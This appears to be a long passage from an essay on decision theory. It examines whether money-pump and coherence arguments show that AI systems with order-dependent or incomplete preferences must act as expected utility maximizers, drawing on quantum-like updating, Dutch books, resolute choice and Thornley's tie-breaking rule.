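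Their axiom A5 requires that once the agent learns the answer is yes, it stops caring about what would have happened if the answer had been no, so it must be indifferent between two lotteries that are the same given a yes. A6 concerns lotteries that are compatible with A and the same given a no. Such lotteries can differ only if the answer is yes, so learning that it is yes should not change which one the agent prefers.

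The argument for the projection rule gives each lottery a substitute that matches it if the answer is yes and gives a prize of zero utility if the answer is no. By A5, an agent that has learned the answer is yes is indifferent between a lottery and its substitute. Any two substitutes are the same if the answer is no, so by A6 the agent still ranks them as it did before it learned the answer. Its earlier ranking of the substitutes therefore determines its new ranking of all lotteries. The substitutes' expected utilities under the earlier ranking are proportional to those the original lotteries would have if the agent's state had moved from ψ to Pψ, rescaled to length 1, which is the change the projection rule prescribes.

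For ordinary probabilities, similar requirements lead to Bayes' rule, the standard way to update them given new evidence. An agent that uses the projection rule is therefore consistent in a recognizable sense, but A6 preserves only its preferences between lotteries compatible with what it has just learned.

### Buying at 99 cents and selling at 51

Danilov and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong with other lotteries. Suppose the agent's state is at 0 degrees, on the line for "yes to A". A lottery that pays 1 on yes is worth 1 to the agent, and a lottery that pays 1 on no is worth 0. Someone then asks question B, whose lines are at 45 and 135 degrees. Whichever answer the agent gives, its new state is 45 degrees from both of A's lines, so both lotteries are now worth cos²45° = 0.5.

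The agent strictly prefers the first lottery now, but it will be indifferent between the two whatever it answers about B. This violates recursive dynamic consistency, which roughly requires that if an agent would rank two lotteries the same way after every possible answer, it ranks them that way now. With ordinary probabilities, a lottery's value now is the average of its values after each answer, weighted by how likely the answers are, so if one answer would lower the value, another must raise it. Here the value falls from 1 to 0.5 after either answer.

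A trader can make the agent in this example lose money, though Danilov and colleagues do not calculate such a loss. A ticket pays a dollar if the answer to A is yes. The agent is certain of a yes, so it values the ticket at a dollar and buys it from the trader for 99 cents. The trader then asks question B. After either answer, the agent values the ticket at 50 cents, so it sells the ticket back for 51 cents. The agent has lost 48 cents, and the trader has taken no risk because nobody had to settle the bet.

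The trader can then repeat this. The agent has just answered B, so it is certain it would give the same answer again. The trader sells it a ticket on that answer for 99 cents, asks A, and buys the ticket back for 51 cents. Alternating between the two questions costs the agent 48 cents a round for as long as it keeps trading. The trader doesn't need to know the agent's state beforehand, because each answer reveals it.

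This is a diachronic Dutch book, which *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (Rescorla, 2016) describes as a series of acceptable bets, offered at different times, that inflict a sure loss. The agent followed a dominated strategy, since it could have kept its money by refusing to trade. But it satisfied A0 to A4 throughout, and a utility function correctly described its preferences each time it traded. Maximizing expected utility at every moment therefore does not protect an agent from dominated strategies if questions change its probabilities in this way.

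For some pairs of incompatible questions, the loss is not certain. In the 30/60-degree example, the agent first values a ticket on A at 75 cents. If the trader then asks B, the agent says yes with probability 0.25 and still values the ticket at 75 cents, or says no with probability 0.75 and values it at 25 cents. Its average price after B is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375 dollars. A trader who sold the ticket for 75 cents and bought it back at the agent's new price would therefore gain 37.5 cents on average, but nothing if the agent said yes to B.

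Danilov and colleagues prove that asking a question in between does not change the lottery's average value if the question is compatible with either the lottery or the agent's state of belief. For example, asking A again would not change the average value of the ticket on A.

An agent that foresees question B would not buy the ticket for 99 cents. It can work out that the ticket will be worth 50 cents to it after either answer, and that it would then sell for 51 and lose 48 cents. If the agent is unsure and assigns probability q to the trader asking B before the bet is settled, it values the ticket at about (1 − q) × 1 + q × 0.5 dollars. Paying 99 cents then makes sense only if q is no more than about 2%.

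In the theory of Danilov and colleagues, if the agent learns that someone has asked the system its bet depends on question B, but doesn't learn the answer, it will still cut the value of the ticket to 50 cents, because either answer would have that effect. In ordinary probability theory, learning that someone has performed a test, without learning the result, gives the agent no reason to change its price.

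### Selling a smartphone

Danilov and colleagues apply their theory to a customer considering a smartphone that costs 300 dollars. The phone is worth 600 to the customer if it is excellent and 100 if it is standard. At first the customer thinks there is a 25% chance that it is excellent and a 75% chance that it is standard. The expected utility of the phone is 0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225, less than the 300 from keeping the money, so the customer does not buy it.

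The seller then starts talking about which celebrities use the phone. The customer asks whether Beyoncé has one, and the seller answers truthfully. In this example, glamour and quality are incompatible perspectives whose lines are 45 degrees apart. Whether the answer is yes or no, the customer now gives "excellent" and "standard" a probability of 50% each. The phone is worth 0.5 × 600 + 0.5 × 100 = 350, so the customer buys it. (The paper prints 400 for this sum, but 350 is also more than the price.)

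By the original probabilities, the customer has paid 300 for a phone worth 225, and the seller told them nothing about its quality. This is not a sure loss, since the phone may turn out to be excellent.

Lambert-Mogiliansky and Calmettes (2019) later tested whether distraction of this kind affects real choices. In *Phishing For (quantum-like) Phools*, they asked 900 people to choose between two projects, one to save elephants and one to save tigers. A randomly selected respondent's choice would decide which project received 50 euros. Respondents might care most about the urgency of the cause or the honesty of the organization. In a separate experiment, the order of questions on these two topics had affected people's answers, which Lambert-Mogiliansky and Calmettes took as a sign that the two topics were incompatible.

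One group answered a question about the topic relevant to their choice, another answered a distracting question about the other topic, and a control group answered neither. Only the distracting question significantly changed people's choices. The published version, *Phishing for (Quantum-Like) Phools* (2021), reports a significant effect of distraction among 1,253 respondents.

An irrelevant question should not affect someone who revises probabilities by Bayes' rule, so the result counts against that model of human choice. It is weaker evidence for the quantum model, because a question about honesty may remind people to give honesty more weight. Even *Quantum Decision Theory* (2024), which favours the quantum approach, concedes that a classical model can always explain such differences.

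Lambert-Mogiliansky and Calmettes also cite an earlier theorem that a questioner who can ask anything can persuade a quantum-like agent of anything. To see how this might work on the sheet of paper, suppose the agent's state starts at 0 degrees, where it is certain of "yes to A". The questioner asks 45 questions, each with its "yes" line 2 degrees further round than the last. After each yes, the agent says yes to the next question with probability cos²2° = 0.9988, so it says yes to all 45 with probability about 95%. If it does, its state ends at 90 degrees, where it is certain of "no to A". A trader who had sold it a ticket on "yes" for 99 cents could then buy the ticket back for about a cent. But few real conversations could supply questions at exactly the angles required.

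### How the two results fit together

Pothos and colleagues show that quantum probabilities avoid Dutch books when the agent prices its bets together, for one planned sequence of questions. Their proof doesn't cover the bets above, where the agent loses 48 cents for certain because it gives the trader one price before question B and another after it.

*Quantum rational preferences and desirability* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2016) similarly proves that a gambler who follows the rules of quantum mechanics when betting on actual physics experiments cannot be made a sure loser. The result has a similar limit, because the gambler declares which bets are acceptable before the experiment, so the bookmaker cannot perform one measurement, wait for the gambler's prices to change, and trade again.

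By the standard of Pothos and colleagues, "A" and "A after B" are different questions and should have different tickets. If the agent's ticket specified its context, it would pay out only if nobody had asked B first. Asking B would then cancel the bet, and the trader would have to refund the 99 cents. The agent loses money because it treats the same ticket as a bet on A when buying and as a bet on A after B when selling.

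Whether the agent has made a mistake depends on what asking the question changes. Suppose Eve's father buys a ticket for 89 cents that pays a dollar if she is on her front at 11. The trader opens the bedroom door at 10 and wakes her, and her chance of being on her front at 11 falls to 50%. The father sells the ticket for 51 cents. He has lost 38 cents, but both of his prices were right given what he knew. An agent with ordinary probabilities would have lost the same amount, because the trader lowered the ticket's value after the father bought it.

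Now suppose the ticket is about whether Linda is a bank teller. Asking whether she is a feminist cannot change the official record of her job. The answer might be evidence about her job, but then the price the agent puts on the ticket should stay the same on average, so if it falls after one answer, it should rise after the other. If it falls whatever the answer, at least one of the buying and selling prices was wrong. Either the agent had no good reason to be so confident when it bought the ticket, or it had no good reason to become less confident before selling.

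Danilov and colleagues defend their agent on the grounds that recursive dynamic consistency is attractive only if the agent's actions don't affect how the uncertainty resolves. This is a good defence of Eve's father, but it fits their own smartphone customer less well, because talking about Beyoncé doesn't change the quality of the phone. They stress that people evaluate a mental picture of a product, and the conversation does change that picture, but the customer gets 600 or 100 from the phone itself.

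Expecting to hold a mistaken opinion later is not irrational in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Christensen's case of someone who has just taken a drug that, in an hour, will make them believe they can fly. They should not start to believe it now, even though a trader could exploit the change in their opinion. Similarly, an agent that knows question B will disturb only its opinion has no reason to lower its price for the ticket on A, but it does have a reason to make sure it doesn't sell the ticket afterwards.

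This test is harder to apply to preferences because there may be no official record to consult. A buyer who thinks about the suffering behind a fur coat may enjoy wearing it less. The question has then changed what the coat is worth to them, just as the opened door changed how Eve slept, so a lower price is correct. If the buyer would enjoy the coat as much as ever but has become unsure of this, they will sell it for too little.

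## Planning ahead and keeping to a plan

An agent that knows its ranking will flip can plan around the flip, or it can make a plan before the flip and keep to it afterwards. Both methods save the parcel agent money in some situations. They also change how it behaves, but only some versions of these methods turn it into an expected utility maximizer.

### One tree and three ways to choose

A decision tree is a diagram of the choices an agent might face. It branches at choice nodes, where the agent picks an option, and at chance nodes, where something like a coin toss settles what happens. Each path through the tree ends in an outcome. A plan specifies what the agent will do at every choice node it might reach.

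Suppose the parcel agent has a booking on the slow road. As before, when it has just thought about speed, it would pay up to 3 dollars to move to the fast road, and when it has just thought about safety, it would pay up to 1 dollar to move to the slow road. A trader asks it about speed and offers the fast road for 1 dollar. If it accepts, the trader asks about safety and offers the slow road back for 50 cents. The agent knows all this in advance. It can end up on the slow road for free, on the fast road for 1 dollar, or on the slow road for 1.50 dollars.

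A naive agent picks the plan it likes best now and takes the first step, without asking whether it will go through with the rest. After thinking about speed, its favorite plan is to buy the fast road for a dollar and keep it, so it buys it. Then it thinks about safety, changes its mind and pays 50 cents to switch back, which leaves it with the road it started with and $1.50 less.

A sophisticated agent works backwards from the end of the tree, which game theorists call backward induction. It predicts that if it accepted the first offer, it would also accept the second and end up on the slow road with 1.50 less. So it refuses the first offer and keeps its booking and its money.

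A resolute agent also starts from the plan it likes best now, but it keeps to that plan. It buys the fast road for a dollar, then refuses the second offer, although by then it would rather accept.

In 1955, the economist Robert Strotz studied conflicts of this kind in people whose preferences change over time. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* describes someone who spreads their spending over three periods and whose tastes change after the first. A naive person makes the first decision according to their present tastes and later divides what is left according to the new ones. A sophisticated person allows for the new tastes from the start. Resolute choice is mainly the work of the philosopher Edward McClennen, who defends it in full in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

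The sophisticated agent avoids a loss in this tree, but it doesn't get what it wants. At the first node, it would rather pay a dollar for the fast road than take the slow road for free. It would even pay up to 2 dollars more to lock in its new booking and rule out the second offer.

### Where Hammond's argument needs separability

The sophisticated agent obeys the principle of separability, deciding at each node as though its problem began there. The resolute agent breaks it. A well-known argument for expected utility depends on this principle. The economist Peter Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derived the theory from requirements on how an agent behaves across whole decision trees. A forum summary of *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, which Hammond called very good, lists the premises. Three of them do most of the work:

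- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same consequences available, the agent must end up with the same ones in both.
- Consistency: at any node, the agent does what it would do if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
- Unrestricted domain: the agent has a rule for every finite tree.

An agent that meets all three ranks lotteries completely and transitively, and its ranking satisfies independence. Adding continuity gives expected utility.

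The second premise is separability, which requires people to treat a later choice as a problem of its own. The argument applies it to the person who prefers a certain million dollars to a 90% chance of five million, but prefers a 45% chance of five million to a 50% chance of one million. In one decision tree, a coin is tossed first, and the person chooses between the certain million and the gamble only if they win. Under separability they take the million, so the whole tree gives them a 50% chance of a million. In a second tree, they choose before the toss. The same two lotteries are available, so consequentialism requires them to end up with a 50% chance of a million again. But they prefer the 45% chance of five million, so they cannot meet both premises. The conflict disappears without separability, because a resolute person can decide before the toss to take the gamble, keep to that plan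 if they win, and get the 45% chance of five million in both trees.

The argument for a single ranking has the same structure. Suppose an agent would choose x from x, y and z, and faces them in a tree where it first either takes z or moves on to a choice between x and y. Consequentialism requires it to end with x, so it picks x at the second node. Consistency then implies that it would also pick x if x and y were the only options. Removing an option it did not choose therefore never changes its choice, which is the condition that gave a single ranking in Rubinstein and Salant's theorem about lists.

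Consistency also requires that what the agent does at a node not depend on how it got there. An agent whose ranking still reflects a question it answered earlier breaks this requirement even if it never makes a plan. Consequentialism adds that the shape of the tree, including the order of the offers, must not matter. Hammond's theorem therefore can't show that an order-dependent agent should drop its order-dependence, because two of its premises already exclude such an agent. The requirement has not been weakened since. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) describes the argument as covering every finite tree, including whatever remains of a tree once the agent is partway through it.

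Mark Machina objected in 1989 that what an agent should do next can depend on options it no longer has. Gustafsson recounts Machina's example in *Money-Pump Arguments*. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. Once the coin lands for Abigail, the mother prefers that Abigail get it. Her preference seems to have changed because the coin could have landed for Benjamin, even though that possibility is now closed. Gustafsson replies that getting a treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from getting it through favouritism, so the mother's choice still depends only on what lies ahead. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restates the 1988 argument in terms of avoiding predictable regret and concludes that preferences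 of the kind Machina defended are irrational.

### A pump for agents with foresight

Sophisticated choice fails against Gustafsson's money pump for agents with foresight. As in the earlier example, the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The trader asks for a small fee to leave the agent alone with A. If the agent refuses, the trader offers B, and if it refuses again, the trader offers C. The agent pays the fee because it predicts that refusing would leave it with B, although it could have kept A for free by refusing all three times.

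An earlier pump repeated any offer that the agent rejected. Gustafsson considers it weaker because it assumes that the agent would keep trusting its own rationality even after choosing irrationally. The newer pump ends with the first payment, so it does not need to assume as much. Suppose the agent could reach the third offer without having chosen irrationally. It would then still be rational and would take C. At the second offer, the agent would know this, so refusing B would be irrational, and the agent could not have reached the third offer rationally. By the same reasoning, it could not rationally reach the second offer, so its only rational choice at the first is to pay the fee.

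Gustafsson assumes that all three preferences hold throughout. But the argument uses each preference at only one node, so an agent without cyclic preferences can also be exploited if its ranking changes between nodes in the right way. If preferences depend on order, two options are enough. Suppose the parcel agent now has a booking on the fast road and has just thought about speed. The trader asks for 1 dollar to go away. If the agent refuses, the trader will ask about safety and then offer the slow road for free. The agent predicts that it would accept. It currently values the slow road at 3 dollars less than the fast road, so it pays the dollar. It could have kept the fast road for free by refusing twice, and under both of its rankings it prefers that to keeping the fast road for a dollar.

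The other two ways of choosing do better here. The naive agent refuses to pay because it expects to keep the fast road, then takes the slow road when the offer comes. The resolute agent refuses both the payment and the offer.

| Way of choosing | Starting on the slow road | Starting on the fast road |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Slow road, $1.50 paid | Slow road, nothing paid |
| Sophisticated | Slow road, nothing paid | Fast road, $1 paid |
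| Resolute | Fast road, $1 paid | Fast road, nothing paid |

The trader can take more from the sophisticated agent by adding offers at the start of the second tree. Without these offers, the agent would pay just under 3 dollars to keep the fast road. If the trader asks about safety one step earlier, the agent would pay just under 4 dollars for the slow road, because it foresees the 3-dollar payment and now values the slow road 1 dollar more. One step before that, just after thinking about speed, it would pay just under 7 dollars to keep the fast road. Every two further steps add almost 4 dollars, which is what a trader could take from a short-sighted version of this agent in one round trip. Gustafsson similarly extends the money pump against cyclic preferences until the agent pays over a million dollars.

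Whether the pump works depends on the order in which the agent considers its options when it thinks ahead. An agent might value A and B at 10 dollars each and add 2 for whichever it considers last. It holds A, and the trader wants 1 dollar to leave it alone and will otherwise offer it B for free. If offered B, the agent will take it. If it considers the trader's demand last now, A minus a dollar scores 11 against 10 for B, and it pays. If thinking ahead makes it consider B last, B scores 12 against 9, so it refuses to pay, later accepts B, and loses nothing. A trader who has tested the agent only on isolated pairs might also mispredict its later choices, since earlier offers can change them.

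This pump also differs from Gustafsson's in that the parcel agent's preferences differ from node to node. Hedden had compared an agent that loses money over time to two prisoners who betray each other, neither of whom need be irrational. Gustafsson answers that the prisoners have different preferences, whereas the agent in a money pump has the same preferences throughout and should be able to coordinate with itself. That answer does not work for the parcel agent, because its preferences do not stay the same. The trader still gets its money, but the loss is weaker evidence that any of the agent's preferences is irrational.

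### Choosing against a present preference

A resolute agent with cyclic preferences can escape Gustafsson's pump by planning to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan. At the third offer, however, it has to keep A even though it prefers C. Gustafsson objects that this is irrational, because the agent's preferences are meant to cover everything it cares about, including any value it places on keeping to its plan. If it still prefers C after taking all of that into account, it has no further reason to keep A.

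McClennen defends resolute choice on pragmatic grounds, holding that a way of choosing should be judged by its results. The resolute agent ends up with A and all its money, while a sophisticated agent with the same preferences and foresight pays for A. McClennen presents the usual requirements of ordering and independence as consequences of several plausible conditions on choice over time, and argues that these conditions can conflict. If separability makes an agent lose something it wants at every stage, that is a reason to doubt that rationality requires separability.

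Gustafsson accepts that the results may justify adopting the plan, but not taking its last step. At the first offer, the alternative to the plan is to pay a fee. By the third offer, the alternative is C, which the agent prefers to A, so the plan no longer helps it get what it wants. McClennen also suggested that a resolute agent changes its preferences to fit its plan, so it never has to choose against them. Gustafsson thinks an agent that has to change its preferences to avoid a loss has conceded that something was wrong with them. Changing them would also have to be added to the decision tree as an option, and the trader could make it expensive.

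These replies are weaker against order-dependence. If the parcel agent has bought the fast road and then thinks about safety, it can think about speed again before it answers the trader. It then prefers the fast road, so refusing the trade doesn't conflict with anything it wants at that moment. It hasn't permanently changed its ranking, and it can still choose the slow road next week if it starts by thinking about safety. It is hard to see how a trader could charge the agent for thinking about speed again.

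It may also be reasonable to resist a preference that misrepresents what the agent cares about, as Thoma argues in the case of temptation. Arguments for resisting a temporary preference fail if preferences are the final standard of rational choice. But if the standard is the agent's more basic desires, resisting can be rational, usually without any special theory of plans. On that view, the last-item agent can ignore its bonus, but it is less clear that the parcel agent should ignore safety whenever it has planned with speed in mind.

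For coherence arguments, whether the last refusal is irrational matters less than whether a machine could make it. The first premise concerns agents that pursue dominated strategies, and an agent that reliably keeps its plans avoids the losses in both trees, whether or not philosophers call that refusal irrational. But the objection still matters in practice, because a system that always acts on its current ranking will drop the plan as soon as the ranking changes. Something in the system has to make it follow the plan instead.

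### When the plan only has to break ties

Keeping a plan is easier for an agent with incomplete preferences. In an example from *Why Not Subagents?*, an agent prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom, but has no preference between either of them and anchovy. This lack of preference can't be indifference, because then pepperoni and mushroom would both have the same utility as anchovy, which would make them equally good. So no utility function can represent the agent's preferences.

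Hammond's framework does not allow such gaps. Hammond defines weak preference by which options are acceptable in a choice between two, and assumes that at least one always is, so completeness follows. An agent that finds both mushroom and anchovy acceptable counts as indifferent between them, and the transitivity requirement then rules out its preferences.

Gaps in an agent's preferences can leave it with a worse outcome than it could have had, as two simple trees show. In the first, called single souring, the agent holds pepperoni, swaps it for anchovy, and then swaps the anchovy for mushroom. Neither swap goes against a preference, but the agent ends up with something worse than it started with. In the second, called single sweetening, the agent holds mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. If it trades only for things it prefers, it refuses the anchovy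 and never gets the pepperoni.

In both trees the agent could also have chosen well, so neither forces a loss. Gustafsson therefore built a pump that does. Suppose the agent holds pepperoni, and its gap between pepperoni and anchovy is wide enough that a dollar or two on either side makes no difference. The trader makes these offers in turn, moving on to the next only if the agent refuses:

1. Keep the pepperoni and pay 1 dollar.
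2. Keep the pepperoni and pay 2 dollars.
3. Take anchovy for free.
4. Choose between pepperoni for free and anchovy for 1 dollar.

The agent might choose either option at the last stage, so refusing the free anchovy at stage 3 risks paying a dollar for anchovy and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to free anchovy. A cautious agent therefore takes it. That makes stage 2 a choice between free anchovy and pepperoni for 2 dollars, and the agent might choose either. Refusing the first offer, pepperoni for 1 dollar, thus risks paying 2 dollars for the same pizza and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to paying 1. So the agent accepts the first offer and pays 1 dollar for a pizza it could have kept for free.

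Thornley's rule blocks this reasoning. An agent that follows it never settles on an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. Once it has refused free anchovy, it will not pay a dollar for anchovy, so it keeps the pepperoni at stage 4. Once it has refused to pay 1 dollar, it will not pay 2. It can foresee this at the start, so it can refuse the first offer without risk. In comments on the forum LessWrong, where he writes as EJT, Thornley contrasts this with the resolute agent in the cyclic case, which has to choose against a strict preference. An agent with gaps never has to, because its earlier choices only decide between options where it had no preference.

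Gustafsson grants that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required agents to keep such plans, but he sees nothing irrational in dropping one. At stage 4, the free anchovy is no longer available, and the agent prefers neither remaining option to the other, so it can rationally take either. He may be right about rationality, but a coherence argument has to show more than that a loss is permissible. If an agent can avoid the loss just by always breaking ties in line with its past choices, a capable system can keep its preferential gaps without losing money.

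*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) turns the idea into a formal rule with proofs, building on a rule from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015). Bradley's agent discards every option that it ranks below another, and then any option that it regards as exactly as good as a discarded one. Petersen's agent applies this rule to whole plans. Among the plans that are acceptable now, it then breaks ties by avoiding any that another of them beat at an earlier point. The agent's preferences need not be transitive, as long as no cycle of preference and indifference contains a strict preference.

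Petersen proves that when nothing is uncertain, an agent using this rule never ends up with a dominated plan, whether it chooses naively or by backward induction. Bradley's rule alone does not guarantee this for backward induction. Petersen's results extend to uncertain outcomes, though the result for naive choice then requires that the chance of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The proofs also assume that preferences stay stable from node to node, so they do not automatically cover an agent whose ranking flips.

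They can still help such an agent if it counts something as a preference only when both its rankings agree. Suppose the parcel agent does this. Both rankings favour the slow road if the fast one costs over 3 dollars more, and both favour the fast road if the slow one costs over 1 dollar more. Between those two points the agent has a gap in its preferences, and the latest question determines its choice. In the first tree, it buys the fast road for a dollar. It then refuses to pay 50 cents to go back, because it would end up with the slow road at a total cost of 1.50 dollars, which both rankings place below the free slow road it turned down. In the second tree, it refuses to pay for the fast road because it can keep that road for free.

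The same rule also limits losses when a trader keeps offering new items. An agent that uses its memory only to refuse to buy back old items can lose a dollar on every new one. Suppose the last-item agent follows Thornley's rule, and counts A as better than B only if it prefers A whichever it considers last. It starts with an item worth 10 dollars and pays a dollar for each of two new items that are also worth 10. A third fee would leave it with a net value of 7 dollars, which it ranks below the original item in either order, so it refuses. It therefore loses at most 2 dollars in total, however many new items the trader offers. Without the rule, it could lose almost 2 dollars on every trade.

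Whether this answers Gustafsson's objection depends on whether the flipped ranking is a real preference. If the agent truly prefers the slow road after thinking about safety, it still chooses against a strict preference when it refuses to go back. If only the shared part of the two rankings expresses what it wants, the plan breaks a tie that would otherwise have been broken by the order in which it considered things.

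### Which order chose the plan?

A resolute agent with a stable ranking keeps to a plan that was best by standards it still holds, whereas an order-dependent agent's plan was best only under the order it happened to use when planning.

Suppose two copies of the parcel agent each have to choose a road for the month. The first copy's booking form ends with the question about speed, and the second's ends with the question about safety. The first copy books the fast road, the second books the slow one, and both plan to refuse all changes. Every morning a trader asks one of the two questions and offers to switch roads for 50 cents. Both copies refuse every time, so neither loses any money. The fast road is worth 3 dollars more than the slow one in the ranking the first copy used, but 1 dollar less in the ranking the second used. Since neither road is better in both rankings, neither copy has followed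 a dominated strategy.

An observer would conclude that the copies want different things, although they would give the same answers to any given series of questions. Avoiding losses does not determine which of the two plans a copy should adopt.

It is hard to say why the agent should follow the earlier order rather than the later one. Gustafsson holds that merely having adopted a plan gives an agent no reason to stick to it. Keeping to any fixed order would stop the trader equally well, so choosing the earlier one is at most a convenient rule. A better justification would be a reason to trust one order more, such as evidence from designers that an agent makes fewer mistakes when it considers safety last. But that would already be a reason against the other order before any trader appeared.

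Resolute choice also moves the trader's opportunity to the start of the plan. Someone who controls the question on the booking form can sell the first copy the fast road for almost 3 dollars more than the slow one, though only once. How well resolute choice protects the agent depends on how long its plans last. If the agent makes a new plan each morning, a trader can ask about speed on Monday and sell it the fast road, then ask about safety on Tuesday and sell it the slow road again. The agent pays almost 4 dollars every two days, even though it keeps every plan it makes.

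### Rankings that memory completes

An agent that starts with gaps in its preferences can come to act as if it had a complete ranking. Suppose the pizza agent, which already prefers pepperoni to mushroom, takes whichever item comes first on the menu when it has no preference, and treats that pick as settled from then on. If its first menu reads "mushroom, anchovy", it takes mushroom, and its ranking becomes pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy. If its first menu reads "anchovy, pepperoni", it takes anchovy, and its ranking becomes anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom. In both cases, one choice fills every gap and determines whether anchovy comes first or last.

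Someone who meets the agent later will find a utility function that fits all its choices involving these three pizzas, but could not tell that the function came from a menu. To rank all lotteries this way, the agent would have to face many more choices and extend each pick to new lotteries in a way that satisfies independence.

An agent can follow Thornley's rule without this habit. Thornley describes an agent that trades A for B, then B for A, and declines to trade A for a slightly better version of B. It never settles for anything worse than an option it turned down. No complete ranking fits these choices, because the first two trades would make A and B equally good, and the agent would then have to accept the better B.

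Petersen limits how much of a ranking his rule can fill in when the agent meets unforeseen options. In the cases he covers, the rule fills in nothing if no new options turn up. If some do, the amount it fills in stays below a limit set by how many options the agent can't compare with one another, however many choices the agent faces. He argues that when the agent foresees its choices, settling on a plan does not amount to forming a preference. A mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards the hay. Anyone watching can then predict where it will end up, but both options were equally open to it when it set off.

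An AI system's actions after it starts may matter more for predicting it than the alternatives it could have chosen. If it chose one plan at the start for every situation it will face, people who encounter it later will deal only with behavior that follows that plan.

### Which of these agents maximize expected utility?

An order-dependent agent that makes one resolute plan for its whole existence will afterwards act like an expected utility maximizer, provided its ranking when it makes the plan satisfies the axioms. Its utility function will represent that ranking. The pizza agent that treats every pick as permanent comes to act like an expected utility maximizer more gradually. The coherence argument's conclusion therefore holds in both cases, but the utility function depends partly on the order of the first questions or menus.

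With shorter plans, the agent acts on one ranking within each plan and may act on another in the next. Thornley makes a similar point about the resolute agent with cyclic preferences. It chooses B over the option "A minus a fee" when its plan requires this, but would choose A minus a fee if it faced the same two options with no plan, so no single utility function fits both choices.

Sophisticated choice does not produce an expected utility maximizer either. When it starts on the fast road, the parcel agent pays a dollar for something it could have had for free, so its plan is not the best available under any utility function that values money. Because the trader keeps the dollar, foresight alone also does not protect the agent from dominated strategies.

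The hardest case for the first premise is the agent that follows Thornley's rule and lets order decide only where its two rankings disagree. It avoids dominated strategies by the standard both rankings share. Yet it may take the fast road today and the slow road tomorrow at the same prices, and do so again after either road becomes a few cents cheaper. Avoiding dominated strategies requires it to remember what it has turned down, so a trader can still exploit it if its memory is wiped between sessions.

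## Whether order can be written into the outcomes

An agent that pays to swap A for B and then pays to swap back seems to have lost money for nothing, because it ends up with the item it started with. Its defender can reply that the order of the offers is part of the outcome, so "B, offered second" may differ from "B, offered first" in a way that matters to the agent. If so, the agent has never ranked the same two options in opposite ways, and it has broken no axiom.

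### Four outcomes instead of two

Take the agent that adds 2 dollars to the value of whichever of two 10-dollar items it considers last. No single ranking of A and B fits its choices, so the defender uses four outcomes:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| A, considered first | 10 |
| A, considered last | 12 |
| B, considered first | 10 |
| B, considered last | 12 |

When A comes first, the agent takes "B, considered last" (utility 12) over "A, considered first" (utility 10). When B comes first, it takes "A, considered last" (utility 12) over "B, considered first" (utility 10). One utility function now explains both choices. The agent also satisfies invariance, but only because the two choices no longer have any option in common.

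Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine the same move in an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite guest never takes the largest slice of cake. The guest takes the medium slice when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small slice when offered only the small and the medium. No ranking of the three slices fits both choices. If the options are instead described as "largest slice", "next-largest slice" and so on, the guest prefers the next-largest both times. Baccelli and Mongin object that this solution is trivial. The rule that removing an unchosen option should not change the choice now holds because the smaller menu is no longer part of the larger one.

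Redescribing the items also doesn't excuse everything the last-item agent does. Suppose it holds A and knows it will get three offers to swap its item for the other one, for a dollar each time. As before, accepting all three leaves it with 9 and refusing all three leaves it with 10. By the four-outcome table, an agent that maximized the new utilities with foresight would refuse twice and accept only the last offer, for a total of 11. The short-sighted agent pays three times instead of once, so its strategy is still dominated. To excuse all three payments, the defender has to write the whole series of swaps into the outcome and suppose that the agent values the swapping.

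### Combinations that nobody can offer

With four outcomes, the completeness axiom requires the agent to have a preference between "A, considered last" and "B, considered last", although only one item on a list can come last. The agent's choices from the two lists show only that it prefers each item to the other when that item comes last. Those choices would be the same if "A, considered last" had a utility of 50 instead of 12.

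Savage's theorem, which also derives the agent's probabilities, requires more. The agent must have preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to possible states of the world. Suppose a coin toss decides which item the agent sees first. One assignment gives the agent "B, considered last" if the coin puts B first. Nobody could offer that bet, and it is hard to say what it would mean to prefer it.

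One way round this is a theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed, and that Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, introduced to economists. In this theory, preferences concern propositions, such as "I get B". The value of a proposition p is the average value of the different ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities:

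$$V(p) = \sum_i P(p_i \mid p)\,V(p_i).$$

If B is equally likely to come first or last, getting B is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 11 to the agent. "B came first and was considered last" is a contradiction, so the agent needs no preference about it.

The theory has its own difficulty when an outcome's value depends on what might have happened instead, as it does for the mother who wants both children to have had a chance at the treat. Bradley and Stefánsson handle such cases by adding propositions about what would have happened. They can then describe these preferences as maximizing a value of Jeffrey's kind, but not as maximizing expected utility. This solution is awkward for a coherence argument, which is meant to show that coherent agents maximize expected utility.

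### A utility function for any behaviour

Once any difference between outcomes may count, every agent maximizes something. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised this objection to coherence arguments in 2018. Take any policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, where a situation includes everything that has happened so far. Now define a utility function over complete histories h:

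$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one the policy prescribes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows the policy is certain to get 1, and nothing can do better. The construction works for a robot that lies on the ground and twitches, and for the last-item agent, which counts as a perfect maximizer even while a trader empties its account. So knowing only that a system maximizes the expectation of some utility function doesn't help an observer predict what it will do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same point with an "agent" that does nothing, and say that stronger conclusions usually need further assumptions, such as limits on which utility functions are allowed.

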